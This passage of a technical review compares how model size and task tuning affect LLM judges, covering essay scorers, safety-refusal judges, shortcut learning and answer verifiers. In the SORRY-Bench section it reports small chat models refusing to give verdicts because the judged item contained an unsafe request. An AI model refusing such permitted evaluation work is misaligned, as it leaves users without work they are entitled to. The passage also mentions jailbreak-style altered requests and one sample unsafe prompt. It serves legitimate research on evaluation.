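Telling a model how long an essay is helps some models but not others. Hou, Ciuba and Li (2025), in *Improve LLM-based Automatic Essay Scoring with Linguistic Features*, added ten counts to the prompt, including the number of words and sentences. This raised the 7-billion-parameter Mistral's result on ASAP from 0.454 to 0.492, close to GPT-4's, but lowered GPT-4's from 0.499 to 0.488.

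Rangel and Davalos also tested four proprietary models from Anthropic on the first 50 essays. With the same prompt and no calibration, Claude Fable 5.1 reached a QWK of 0.748 and Claude Opus 5.5 reached 0.734, while the best open model on those essays reached 0.610. If the result holds, a more capable model can get close to human agreement without calibration, which would contradict the conclusion that capability isn't the limit. But the sample is very small, and the 95% interval for Fable 5.1 runs from 0.59 to 0.85, overlapping those of the best open models. Some models may also have been trained on these public essays. Even a clear lead would be weak evidence about the effect of parameter count, since the other two Claude models scored 0.613 and 0.511 and the sizes of all four are unpublished.

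### Scorers trained on marked essays

Models that have trained on human-scored essays do much better than any of the untuned open models. Ormerod and Kehat (2025), in *Long Context Automated Essay Scoring with Language Models*, trained six models on the 17,307 training essays of ASAP 2.0 and tested them on another 7,421. Five were small models that output a score directly and can't hold a conversation, and the sixth was a Llama chat model:

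| Model | Parameters | QWK |
| --- | --- | --- |
| XLNet | 110 million | 0.784 |
| Mamba | 130 million | 0.797 |
| Longformer | 149 million | 0.798 |
| ModernBERT | 149 million | 0.790 |
| DeBERTa | 183 million | 0.790 |
| Llama | 8 billion | 0.792 |

Longformer has about one five-thousandth as many parameters as GLM-5.2, which scored 0.604 without task tuning. The two scores come from different essays in the same collection, but that difference is far too small to explain the gap. Among the trained models, size made no visible difference, even between 149 million and 8 billion parameters.

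All six models exceeded the QWK of 0.745 between human raters. That doesn't make them better markers than people, because they were trained to reproduce the final scores in this particular collection, including whatever weight its raters gave to length. Their overall QWK is also somewhat inflated because about 80% of the test essays came from grade 10, where QWK was around 0.80, compared with 0.64 to 0.70 in grades 6 and 8.

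Most schools don't have 17,000 marked essays for one rubric. Gayed (2026), in *AiAWE*, used 480 essays from the TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers. The essays covered two topics, and each had an averaged human score in half-point steps from 1 to 5. Gayed trained Google's Gemma 3 27B on 120 of them using LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. On the other 360 essays, the model reached a QWK of 0.828.

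The larger model that it beat, Llama 3.3 70B, reached 0.777 after Gayed tuned it with LoRA on the same 120 essays with identical settings. The result therefore compares two tuned models from different families, and can't show that a small tuned model beats a large general one. Gayed tested neither model without tuning, so it is also unclear how much tuning improved either one.

Score compression explains part of Llama's deficit. The raters gave 71 of the test essays a 4.5 or 5, compared with 43 for Gemma and 18 for Llama. But Llama also had a lower Pearson correlation with the raters than Gemma did (0.814 against 0.852), and uniform compression of the scale wouldn't affect that correlation. Identical settings also may not have suited the two models equally well. In pilot runs, Llama stopped writing feedback when Gayed enlarged the set of added parameters, but Gemma did not.

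Gayed concludes that size doesn't reliably predict performance after LoRA tuning. One pair of models, with one training run each, is enough to show that the larger model doesn't always perform better, but not to establish whether there is a trend.

Later papers cite two very different figures for Gayed's scorer, 0.828 and 0.70. The lower one comes from a follow-up, Gayed's *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026), and measures something else:

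| | Original test | Follow-up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Essays used for tuning Gemma | 120 | 480 |
| Test essays | 360 | 12,100 |
| Topics | the same two as in tuning | eight new ones |
| Scale | half points from 1 to 5 | low, medium, high |
| QWK | 0.828 | 0.702 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, tuned the same way | 0.777 | not tested |

The follow-up used the version of the scorer that runs on Gayed's public website. That version was trained on all 480 essays, which left no marked essays on the original two topics to test it. The 0.828 therefore comes from the version that had 120 essays held out for testing.

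The fall from 0.828 to 0.702 can't be attributed to the new topics alone, because the scale also changed. The follow-up's essays have only three public grades, so an essay that deserves a 2 but gets a 2.5 counts as a full step wrong, from low to medium. Performance was steady across the eight new topics, with QWK between 0.677 and 0.730.

Shibata and Miyamura tested untuned models on 1,100 essays from the same TOEFL collection with the same three grades, so their results are a better comparison for the tuned Gemma's 0.702. GPT-4o reached only 0.238 when it scored each essay directly. Llama 3.1 8B reached 0.633 by comparing pairs of essays, and GPT-4o-mini, whose size is unpublished, reached 0.658 the same way. The tuned Gemma is still slightly ahead.

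Tuning didn't remove score compression. Gemma put 60.1% of the TOEFL essays in the medium band, compared with 54.3% for the human raters, and it rated 42.3% of the low essays as medium.

Within each human grade, it also gave essays by native speakers of German, French, Italian and Spanish 0.21 to 0.33 points more on average than those by native speakers of Japanese, Korean and Chinese. Gayed can't tell whether this is bias or a real difference in quality that three grades are too coarse to record. If it is bias, a single set of cut-points wouldn't correct it, because cut-points treat all essays with the same model score alike.

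## What instruction tuning on curated domain data changes

Tuned essay scorers can beat untuned models with thousands of times as many parameters, but Gayed's tuned Gemma still gave too many essays the middle grade. Results like these show that task tuning helps, but not what the model has learned. It may have become better at judging essays, or it may have learned only the raters' preferences and the expected answer format, which would be less useful with other raters.

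### From labelled items to a tuned judge

Task tuning trains a model on pairs of instruction and response, made from items that experts or a stronger model have already judged.

Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *SORRY-Bench*, used this procedure to train judges that decide whether a chatbot complied with an unsafe request. A record in their format looks roughly like this:

| Part of the record | Content | Counts towards the loss? |
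| --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction | Give 1 if the reply directly helps with the request, otherwise 0 | No |
| Request | Write a tweet calling climate change a hoax | No |
| Reply | The tweet, followed by a note that it is fictional | No |
| Verdict | 1 | Yes |

The verdict is 1 because the reply supplies the tweet, and the labelling rules ignore disclaimers.

Training then lowers the cross-entropy loss on the response:

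loss = −(1/n) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

Here n is the number of tokens in the correct response, and each p is the probability the model gives one of those tokens, given everything before it. This is the pretraining loss without the terms for the prompt's tokens. The response above is a single digit, so a model that gives "1" a probability of 0.2 has a loss of 1.61, and a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11.

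If the training loss included the prompt, the verdict would be one token among hundreds, and the model would mostly learn to predict prompts. Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023) found in *Prometheus* that judges trained that way performed poorly.

The training can be short. Xie and colleagues made three passes through 2,640 records in batches of 32, which took only about 250 parameter updates.

Updating every parameter of a large model takes a lot of memory. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Gayed used for the essay scorers, avoids this by training only a small addition. For a table of parameters W, the tuned version is:

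tuned W = W + (α/r) × B × A

If W is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank r of 16, B is 4,096 × 16 and A is 16 × 4,096, so training adjusts 131,072 numbers, less than 1% of the original count. The constant α scales the addition. Pyrih, Rebmann and van der Aa (2025), in *LLMs that Understand Processes*, set both r and α to 16 to tune models with 70 and 123 billion parameters. Higher ranks brought no consistent improvement.

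### How Prometheus got its training data

Prometheus is an early example of a judge trained on a large curated set. Kim and colleagues wanted it to apply any rubric a user might write, so the data had to cover many rubrics. They built the set in four stages:

1. The researchers wrote 50 rubrics by hand, each with a criterion and a description of what earns each score from 1 to 5.
2. GPT-4 saw four of these at a time, invented new ones and paraphrased them, until there were 1,000.
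3. GPT-4 wrote 20 instructions to suit each rubric, 20,000 in all. A rubric about whether a text is formal enough for one's boss, for instance, doesn't suit a maths problem.
4. For each instruction, GPT-4 wrote five responses, one aimed at each score, along with feedback that justified the score. This produced 100,000 records. It also wrote a second top-scoring response to serve as the reference answer.

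The training data had 20,000 responses for each score, and response length was about the same across scores. Otherwise the judge might have learned to give one score more often or to score longer answers higher.

Kim and colleagues tuned Llama 2 chat models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on these records. The test below used new instructions and 50 rubrics that were not in the training data. The figures are Pearson correlations with the score that GPT-4 had aimed at when it wrote each response:

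| Judge | Parameters | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 chat | 7 billion | 0.463 |
| Llama 2 chat | 13 billion | 0.450 |
| Llama 2 chat | 70 billion | 0.558 |
| Prometheus | 7 billion | 0.847 |
| Prometheus | 13 billion | 0.860 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023 version) | unpublished | 0.743 |

GPT-4 wrote these responses to match target scores, yet the 7-billion-parameter Prometheus recovered those scores more accurately than GPT-4 did. Better judgement is an unlikely explanation. Kim and colleagues note that a model naturally does better on test items made in the same way as its training data, and Prometheus had been trained on 20,000 responses that GPT-4 wrote to merit a score of 3.

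The feedback was an important part of the training data. When Kim and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter version on scores alone, its correlation fell from 0.847 to 0.673. Leaving out the reference answer lowered it to 0.626, and leaving out the rubric lowered it to 0.745.

Prometheus's scores correlated with human scores at 0.897, compared with 0.882 for GPT-4, but the test had only 45 items and excluded code and mathematics. Prometheus fell well behind GPT-4 on benchmarks unlike its training data.

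Later projects such as xVerify have kept the general method but chosen narrower tasks and involved people more in the labelling. Xie and colleagues used only human labels.

### Tuned judges of safety refusals

SORRY-Bench consists of 440 unsafe requests, ten in each of 44 categories such as fraud, harassment and unqualified medical advice. Xie and colleagues collected 16 replies to each request from various chatbots. Half of the replies were to the plain request, and the rest were to altered versions, such as translations or requests with persuasive arguments added. Six of the researchers labelled the 7,040 replies as compliance or refusal. On a sample of 100 that all six labelled, the average pairwise kappa was 0.905.

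Six replies per request went into training and ten into the test set. This gave the following kappas with the human labels:

| Judge | Parameters | Prompted | Tuned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | unpublished | 0.789 | not tuned |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | unpublished | 0.534 | 0.838 |
| Llama 3 70B | 70 billion | 0.715 | 0.825 |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 0.390 | 0.808 |
| Mistral 7B | 7 billion | 0.539 | 0.810 |
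| Gemma 7B | 7 billion | 0.544 | 0.812 |
| BERT | 110 million | not applicable | 0.746 |

With 4,400 test items, chance could move each kappa by about 0.02 in either direction, so the tuned 7- and 8-billion-parameter models are level with GPT-4o or slightly ahead of it. They are also much faster. Tuned Mistral judged one chatbot's 440 replies in about 11 seconds, compared with about 260 for GPT-4o.

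Among the prompted judges, Llama 3 70B scored 0.325 higher than the 8-billion-parameter version, but tuning reduced the gap to 0.017. Tuned BERT, an older model that cannot hold a conversation, did worse than the other tuned judges but better than the prompted Llama 3 70B. These results are good evidence for the pair claim on a task where prompted models do improve with size. Humans scored 0.905, somewhat above the tuned judges, so noisy labels probably don't explain why the tuned judges' scores are so close.

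The test was easier than it might seem, however, because it used the same requests as the training set. Only the replies were new, and each tuned judge had been trained on six labelled replies to every request. An organisation judging replies to new requests would not have this advantage.

### What the tuned judges gained

A judge can improve through tuning in at least four ways:

- Output format. It learns to give a readable verdict every time.
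- Label convention. It learns what these raters mean by a label, for example that a disclaimer doesn't turn compliance into refusal.
- Decision threshold. It learns how much evidence it needs before it chooses one label over the other.
- Domain knowledge. It learns facts or skills that it needs to tell good items from bad ones.

There is clear evidence that tuning helps models give their verdicts in the required format. Kim and colleagues could hardly get untuned Llama 2 models to write a score in the requested form, and had to write code that recognised variants such as "Score: 4 out of 5". In SORRY-Bench, small chat models often reacted to the unsafe request inside the prompt and declined to give a verdict, which Xie and colleagues counted as disagreement. When Xie and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B to reason before giving a verdict, its kappa was −0.508, and it matched only about 16% of the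 human labels in either category, far fewer than a coin toss would.

Threshold gains show up in the two kinds of error. The table gives the percentage of human-labelled refusals and compliant replies that each judge labelled correctly:

| Judge | Refusals, prompted | Refusals, tuned | Compliance, prompted | Compliance, tuned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B | 97.5 | 91.1 | 49.3 | 93.4 |
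| Gemma 7B | 69.3 | 93.0 | 96.3 | 90.0 |

With prompting alone, Mistral labelled far too many replies as refusals, and Gemma labelled too many as compliance. Instruction tuning corrected both errors, but each model then scored a few points lower on the label it had overused.

A rough calculation suggests that this explains only part of the improvement. Suppose a judge gives each reply an internal score, the scores of refusals and compliant replies form two bell curves of equal width, and the judge answers "compliance" above some cut-off. Its success rates on refusals and on compliant replies then determine how far apart the curves are. Moving only the cut-off could raise Mistral's kappa from 0.54 to about 0.65, and Gemma's from 0.54 to about 0.73. Tuning raised both to 0.81, so both models must also have become better at telling the replies apart, Mistral more than Gemma. The estimate is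 loose because the untuned models may have made some of their errors by refusing to answer.

Four other safety judges, Llama Guard 2, MD-Judge, WildGuard and the HarmBench classifier, were all trained on many labelled safety examples, but their kappas on SORRY-Bench were only 0.36 to 0.61. WildGuard's verdicts leaned towards compliance and the HarmBench classifier's towards refusal. Since the judges had plenty of relevant training data, the most likely problem is that their labels meant something different from SORRY-Bench's. A reply that gives medical advice, for example, complies with the request without being harmful in the ordinary sense.

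Cao and colleagues studied conventions more directly by comparing their 21 judges' choices of the better response with the same judges' answers on 87 separate qualities, such as clarity or correctness. After excluding two judges with severe position bias, they found that two judges who disagreed about the winner still agreed on 85.9% of the quality comparisons. The judges mostly gave the same answers about the qualities but weighted them differently when choosing a winner.

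Cao and colleagues then left the models untouched and fitted a formula that predicts the reference label from a judge's 87 quality comparisons, with separate weights for each data source. For comparison, they also tuned some of the judges with LoRA. The table gives accuracy on held-out pairs, in percent:

| Method | Qwen3.5 4B | Qwen3.5 9B | Qwen3.5 27B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No adaptation | 63.79 | 66.74 | 70.79 |
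| LoRA, 256 labels per source | 65.70 | 66.43 | 70.96 |
| New weights, 256 labels per source | 67.78 | 70.80 | 72.46 |
| New weights, all training labels | 69.49 | 71.58 | 74.29 |
| LoRA, all training labels | 72.94 | 73.50 | 75.65 |

For the 4-billion-parameter model, new weights alone produced 5.7 of the 9.15 points gained from full tuning. This suggests that much of what tuning teaches is how the reference labels weigh qualities the model can already recognise. However, the weighted version also asks 87 questions in both orders for every pair, which gives it far more evidence than a single verdict, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the weights.

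The tuned 4-billion-parameter model beat the untuned 27-billion one, but only with the full training set of roughly 37,500 pairs. LoRA tuning on 256 labels from each of the 17 sources improved the 4-billion model by about 2 points and the others hardly at all. Size still mattered after full tuning, although the gap between the smallest and largest of the three models fell from 7.0 points to 2.7.

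The evidence that tuning adds domain knowledge is the weakest. Full tuning beat new weights for all three Qwen models, so some of the gain could come from added knowledge. Cao and colleagues found that when judges had picked different winners, they agreed much less on factual accuracy (64.2%) and on whether the final answer was correct (66.0%) than on most other qualities. Judging those two qualities may require knowledge or reasoning ability that a different weighting can't provide. But none of these experiments tested what the models knew before and after tuning.

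### When the model learns a shortcut

Tuning can also teach a model to exploit an accidental pattern in the data. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) reports an example from a benchmark for identifying which step in an AI agent's log caused a failure. The paper focuses on 311 logs from a text-based game, each with 30 steps and one deliberate error.

Each error in the benchmark came from an instruction added to the agent's prompt at one step, after which the agent continued. In this game, the steps after that point contained no written reasoning, so in 310 of the 311 logs the faulty step was the last one with reasoning. A program could find it without interpreting the text.

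Xu and Gao tuned Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters and Qwen3 with 8 billion on these logs, twice each. The tuned judges found 99.7% to 100% of the errors in logs from tasks they hadn't trained on. GPT-4.1, whose size is unpublished, found 58.8% from a prompt alone. Xu and Gao then had another model write plausible reasoning for the empty steps and left the error where it was:

| Judge | Change in accuracy (points) |
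| --- | --- |
| Tuned Qwen2.5 1.5B, two runs | −97.7 and −99.0 |
| Tuned Qwen3 8B, two runs | −35.7 and −30.9 |
| Untuned Qwen3 8B | −4.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | −4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −9.0 |

The smaller judge had learned almost nothing except where the reasoning stopped. The 8-billion-parameter judge kept about two-thirds of its accuracy, which may reflect real skill or a different shortcut. A simple classifier that used the words of one step at a time found every error in the original logs, so the wording also revealed the answer. The two tuned models come from different Qwen generations, so the gap between them isn't clear evidence that larger models rely less on shortcuts.

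Testing on separate tasks did not expose the problem because those logs had the same flaw. Kim and colleagues had balanced the scores and lengths of their responses to guard against two possible shortcuts, but researchers can't deliberately balance features they haven't thought to check.

### Medical interviews before and after tuning

*Evaluating the Pre-Consultation Ability of LLMs using Diagnostic Guidelines* (Seo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of tuning at three sizes of one model. The models conducted interviews instead of judging them, so the study bears only indirectly on assessment. Each model asked a simulated patient five multiple-choice questions before a doctor's appointment. The 520 patient profiles covered 26 diseases.

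Two of the four metrics measured how much of the information gathered matched clinicians' diagnostic guidelines, one of them giving extra weight to important items. The other two measured how often a separate model could diagnose the disease from the interview, one allowing a single guess and the other several. GPT-4o-mini played the patient, compared the answers with the guidelines and made the diagnosis.

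Before tuning, Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters did worse than the 7-billion version on three of the four metrics, and the 72-billion version did best. Only accuracy with one guess rose steadily with size. Seo and colleagues then tuned all three with LoRA on about 3,000 interviews that language models had written and clinicians had reviewed. Most scores rose markedly, and the 32-billion model gained the most, but the 72-billion model's diagnostic accuracy with several guesses fell slightly. The tuned 7- and 32-billion models matched or passed GPT-4.1, the best of the untuned models.

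Seo and colleagues suggest that 3,000 interviews were enough for the smaller models but too few for the largest. They didn't vary the number of interviews, so this is a guess.

They also argue that medical knowledge matters little beyond some threshold, because MedGemma, a 4-billion-parameter model tuned on medical data, did worse than human clinicians on most metrics. But MedGemma beat all three general open models of 3 to 7 billion parameters on every metric, so its medical training may well have helped.

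Part of the gain from tuning could also come from format. The scoring counts each option the patient doesn't select as a separate piece of information, such as the absence of dizziness. A model that learned to offer more relevant options with each question could therefore score higher on the guideline metrics without asking better questions.

### Broad instruction tuning

Instruction tuning on many tasks has quite different effects from task tuning, even when all the tasks come from one domain. Pyrih and colleagues worked with records of business processes. In one task, the model decided whether two activities could happen in a given order; for example, an application shouldn't be approved before its review. In another, it judged whether a whole sequence of activities made sense.

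For broad tuning, they trained two large models on related tasks, such as predicting the next activity and drawing a map of the process. They left out both of the judging tasks and used them only for testing. They compared the results with smaller models that had trained on each judging task itself. The table gives macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two labels:

| Model | Parameters | Tuning | Order of two activities | Whole sequence |
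| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 | 70 billion | none on this domain | 0.594 | 0.558 |
| Llama 3 | 70 billion | broad | 0.562 | 0.480 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 123 billion | none on this domain | 0.421 | 0.347 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 123 billion | broad | 0.679 | 0.620 |
| Llama | 8 billion | task | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Mistral | 7 billion | task | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| RoBERTa | under 1 billion | task | 0.85 | 0.77 |

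The 8-billion-parameter Llama tuned on the task beat the broadly tuned 70-billion-parameter one by a wide margin. The large model had never trained on the task, and Pyrih and colleagues call the result unsurprising. They didn't task-tune a large model, so we can't tell from this comparison whether size would help after task tuning. Size made little difference among the three task-tuned models.

Broad tuning improved the format of Llama's answers but not its judgement. Before tuning, it often answered with vague or irrelevant text. Afterwards it gave a clean "True" or "False", but on whole sequences it answered "True" 89.1% of the time, although only half of them were valid. Its F1 fell because its threshold had moved the wrong way. Mistral Large 2 improved on both tasks, so the effect of broad tuning also depends on the model.

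*Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (Munjal, Christophe and colleagues, 2026) compared eight models, from 0.6 billion to 1 trillion parameters, before and after the general instruction tuning that developers apply to nearly all chat models. The tests covered mathematics and clinical calculations. On a set of 500 advanced mathematics problems, instruction tuning raised a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's score from 29.0% to 67.2%, but raised the trillion-parameter Kimi K2's only from 93.8% to 94.2%. On simpler school problems without worked examples, it lowered Llama 3 70B's score from 90.8% to 58.2%.

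That last gap probably overstates the harm. Munjal and colleagues counted a problem as solved if any of 20 attempts was right. Each of a base model's attempts began with a different first token, while the instruction-tuned models ran with almost no randomness, so their 20 attempts were probably nearly identical. The two groups also had different prompts and answer-extraction methods.

The base model's lead also depended on the grading program. For Qwen3 14B on the advanced problems, it was 10.8 points with one program and 0.8 with another. On the clinical benchmark, two 3-billion-parameter base models have identical scores in six of seven categories, which looks like an error. The study provides stronger evidence that general instruction tuning helps small models more than large ones on some tasks, and weaker evidence that it damages reasoning.

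SORRY-Bench compares base and instruction-tuned versions of the same models as judges. Given six worked examples, the base version of Mistral 7B reached a kappa of 0.714, but the instruction-tuned version reached only 0.136. The gap was larger for Gemma 7B (0.639 against −0.545), while the two versions of Llama 3 70B were close (0.718 and 0.743). The small chat models had learned to refuse unsafe requests, and they did so even when the request was only part of the item they had to judge. Fine-tuning on a few thousand labels for the judging task largely undid this.

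*SLMJury* showed with untuned models that small judges don't always need instruction tuning on domain data. More room to reason can also help a small judge. On a test of which noun a pronoun refers to, Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters was 71.43% accurate when limited to ten tokens of output and 94.55% accurate when limited to 8,192.

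## Small models trained to check answers

Between April 2025 and August 2026, five teams published models trained to decide whether a chatbot's final answer is equivalent to a reference answer. Researchers call these models verifiers and use them to score benchmarks and to reward other models during training. The later teams compared their verifiers with the earlier ones, which makes the effects of size and tuning easier to separate on this task.

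### When two answers are equivalent

Suppose the reference answer to an algebra question is (2x − 7)/((x + 1)(x − 2)), and a chatbot writes 3/(x + 1) − 1/(x − 2). Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SCI-Verifier*, use this pair as an example in their grading prompt. The two expressions look quite different, but putting the second over a common denominator gives the first:

3/(x + 1) − 1/(x − 2) = (3(x − 2) − (x + 1)) / ((x + 1)(x − 2)) = (2x − 7) / ((x + 1)(x − 2))

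A verifier can also test a few values of x. At x = 0 both expressions equal 3.5, and at x = 1 both equal 2.5. A mismatch at any value would have shown that they differ.

A chatbot's answer can equal the reference and still be wrong, for example if the question asked for a single fraction and the chatbot didn't give one. *CompassVerifier* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) collects more than 30 patterns of this kind. For example, √8 is acceptable for a reference of 2√2 when the question only asks for a value, but an unsimplified formula fails when the question asks for simplification. Conversely, *AutoVerifier* (Zhao, Shi and Shi, 2026) notes that an applied problem may accept either 1 + 3.14 or 1 + π, although they are different numbers.

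A verifier therefore has to find the final answer in reasoning that may run for pages, do some algebra, and identify which differences matter. Ordinary software does this poorly. Math-Verify, a program that checks whether two expressions are mathematically equal, averaged 65.8% accuracy over the four benchmarks Zhao and colleagues used.

### Training on four kinds of answer

xVerify, the earliest of the five, is the one whose smallest version roughly matched GPT-4o on its own test. To build its training set, Chen and colleagues collected 191,600 responses from 19 models to questions from 24 datasets. They sorted the questions into multiple choice, mathematics, short answers and classification, and selected about 37,000 responses for training.

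Chen and colleagues then added altered copies of the training examples so that the verifier wouldn't depend on one layout. Some copies had options numbered I to IV instead of A to D. Others had mathematical answers that GPT-4o had rewritten in equivalent forms, or a new phrasing of "The answer is B". This brought the training set to 43,204 examples, which they used to tune 14 models from five families.

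The smallest xVerify model beat the 32-billion-parameter CompassJudger on xVerify's own test, where CompassJudger reached an F1 of 91.67% and its 14-billion-parameter version only 63.22%. This lead is weak evidence about the effect of size, because CompassJudger was trained mostly to score and criticise responses. The result suggests that tuning has to match the task.

Size also had an effect that the overall scores do not show. On mathematics questions from datasets not used in training, F1 rose from 80.0% at 0.5 billion parameters to 86.2% at 3 billion and 90.2% at 14 billion, then stopped rising. GPT-4o reached 87.9%. On multiple-choice questions from such datasets, the smallest version did as well as the largest. Extra parameters helped most when the verifier had to determine whether two expressions were equal.

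### A harder test with more kinds of answer

Liu and colleagues built a harder benchmark called VerifierBench. They had Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters judge more than 1.3 million responses, and discarded the items on which all three agreed. DeepSeek-V3 then judged the rest under several prompts, and the items on which its verdicts agreed became training data. People labelled about 5,000 of the remaining items, and 2,817 of those became the test set.

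Liu and colleagues fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen2.5 on 96,832 examples, including many synthetic formulas and common grading mistakes. The largest, CompassVerifier-32B, reached an F1 of 87.7% on VerifierBench. The 0.5-billion-parameter xVerify model reached 70.0%, and GPT-4.1, whose size is unpublished, reached 69.8%.

That tie depends on how one takes the average. The two figures are averages over four subject areas, and xVerify does very well on multiple-choice questions, which make up almost a third of the test. Averaged over seven types of answer instead, xVerify's F1 is 44.7% and GPT-4.1's is 54.0%. The table gives F1 for the six largest types, in percent:

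| Type of answer | xVerify 0.5B | GPT-4.1 | CompassVerifier 3B | CompassVerifier 7B | CompassVerifier 32B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Multiple choice | 96.6 | 91.0 | 96.6 | 96.6 | 97.0 |
| Short text | 36.6 | 64.7 | 59.9 | 79.1 | 79.8 |
| Number | 37.8 | 31.6 | 65.1 | 67.5 | 74.7 |
| Formula | 22.0 | 22.9 | 57.4 | 61.2 | 71.4 |
| Several parts | 25.6 | 44.7 | 69.3 | 75.0 | 89.2 |
| Sequence | 35.0 | 43.3 | 52.5 | 67.1 | 74.6 |

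A typical sequence item asks for 17 words in alphabetical order. One chatbot put "octennial" before "ocean" and got everything else right, so the verifier had to compare the lists word by word.

The three CompassVerifiers were trained on the same data, and the largest has an overall F1 score 7.3 points higher than the smallest (87.7% compared with 80.4%). The gap is almost zero on multiple choice, 14 points on formulas, and about 20 points on sequences and answers with several parts. This is some of the clearest evidence that size can still help after models are tuned for the task.

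The kinds of answer in the training data matter at least as much as model size. The 8-billion-parameter xVerify scored 24.8% on formulas, while the 3-billion-parameter CompassVerifier scored 57.4%. The 8-billion xVerify's overall average was only 0.4 points above that of the 0.5-billion version. xVerify had trained on mathematical answers, but Liu and colleagues added about 18,000 examples on equivalent formulas to CompassVerifier's training data. Their test also favours models trained on the kinds of item it contains.

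The general models' errors were mostly rejections of correct answers. GPT-4o gave the right verdict on 67.2% of the formula items, but its F1 was only 11.0%. Judging by CompassVerifier-32B's results on the same items, GPT-4o accepted fewer than one in ten of the correct formulas.

### Letting the model reason first

Liu and colleagues made every model in that comparison give its verdict immediately. Zheng and colleagues reran VerifierBench and let the general models reason first. Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from an average of 59.1% without reasoning to 85.6%, matching the tuned CompassVerifier-7B, which still answered immediately. GPT-5, whose size is unpublished, reached 91.8%, and CompassVerifier-32B reached 89.9%. The two papers used different prompts and may have averaged differently, but these differences are unlikely to explain a gain of 26 points.

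Much of the tuned verifiers' advantage on VerifierBench came from judging well without reasoning. That is still valuable, because Qwen3-8B wrote about 1,860 tokens per verdict on average, while CompassVerifier wrote one.

Zheng and colleagues built SCI-Verifier by training Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on about 14,000 scientific answers. The models first learned from short samples of reasoning written by larger models. Reinforcement learning then rewarded correct verdicts and penalised overlong output. The finished verifiers write about 490 tokens per verdict on scientific answers.

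The table shows percent accuracy on three benchmarks. Zheng and colleagues built SCI-VerifyBench, which has 500 items each from mathematics, physics, chemistry, biology and general questions. Another team built VerifyBench-Hard.

| Verifier | SCI-VerifyBench | VerifierBench | VerifyBench-Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SCI-Verifier 4B | 85.4 | 92.4 | 88.9 |
| SCI-Verifier 8B | 86.3 | 93.0 | 90.3 |
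| GPT-5 | 84.9 | 91.8 | 90.4 |
| CompassVerifier 32B | 78.0 | 89.9 | 88.3 |

The 8-billion-parameter SCI-Verifier matched GPT-5 on VerifyBench-Hard and scored slightly higher on the other two benchmarks, by margins that could be due to chance. The differences were larger within individual subjects. GPT-5 was right on 88.0% of chemistry items and SCI-Verifier on 80.6%, but SCI-Verifier led by 5 percentage points in each of mathematics, physics and biology.

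SCI-Verifier had its largest lead on answers that language models had rewritten in other forms. GPT-5's accuracy on these fell below 50% in mathematics and physics, while both SCI-Verifier models did much better. Zheng and colleagues see this as a deficiency in handling complex equivalences, but a score below 50% on a yes-or-no question suggests that GPT-5 may also have been applying a different standard. The prompts for rewriting the answers allowed approximations, such as 3.14159 for π or the first terms of a series for sin x, which one grader may accept and another reject. People labelled the test items, and SCI-Verifier's training data came from the same process, so SCI-Verifier had a chance to learn which approximations they accepted, while GPT-5 had only the prompt.

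### How the choice of items affects the ranking

xVerify, CompassVerifier and SCI-Verifier each beat its rivals on the benchmark that its own team built. SCI-Verifier also won on VerifierBench, so a home advantage doesn't account for everything. But a team's training and test sets usually share their kinds of answer, labelling rules and prompt. Liu and colleagues found that xVerify couldn't follow VerifyBench's standard prompt at all.

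How test items are selected can also put particular models at a disadvantage. For SCI-VerifyBench, Zheng and colleagues kept only items on which five models disagreed: gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B, CompassVerifier-32B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. At least one of the five must be wrong on every such item, so the verdicts they gave during selection can't average more than 80% accuracy. In the published results, the five models average 76.0%. GPT-5 and the SCI-Verifiers weren't used to select items, so they had no such limit. CompassVerifier-32B's 8-point deficit is therefore partly due to the selection.

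Feng, An and colleagues (2025), in *CoSineVerifier*, tested many of the same models on what appears to be the same benchmark, and got much higher scores:

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Accuracy, SCI-Verifier's team (%) | Accuracy, CoSineVerifier's team (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 | 74.4 | 82.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 | 74.5 | 83.9 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 21 | 70.3 | 85.0 |
| CompassVerifier-32B | 32 | 78.0 | 85.5 |
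| Llama 3.3 70B | 70 | 78.6 | 84.8 |

The prompt probably explains some of the gap. When Zheng and colleagues tried a different prompt, gpt-oss-20b rose from 70.3% to 78.1%. The two teams' results for one model differ by more than most of the models differ from each other. If CompassVerifier-32B's score is 85.5%, SCI-Verifier's lead over it almost disappears.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that model scale "does not have a decisive impact", and their benchmark results mostly support this. Qwen3 improved only from 74.4% at 4 billion parameters to 75.6% at 235 billion (22 billion active), and the three CompassVerifiers scored 76.9%, 76.3% and 78.0% in order of size. gpt-oss is an exception, scoring 70.3% at 20 billion parameters and 81.2% at 120 billion, though only the smaller version was among the five models that determined the selection.

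The conclusion doesn't extend to the other benchmarks. In the same paper, the CompassVerifiers' scores on VerifierBench rose with size from 82.4% to 89.9%. Feng and colleagues tuned models of 4 and 32 billion parameters to answer without reasoning, and the larger one scored 4.6 points higher on VerifyBench-Hard but only 0.5 higher on the science benchmark. One plausible reason for the smaller gap is that many of the science items depend on which approximations the labellers accepted, and extra parameters don't help a model predict that.

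### Tools, rules and newer general models

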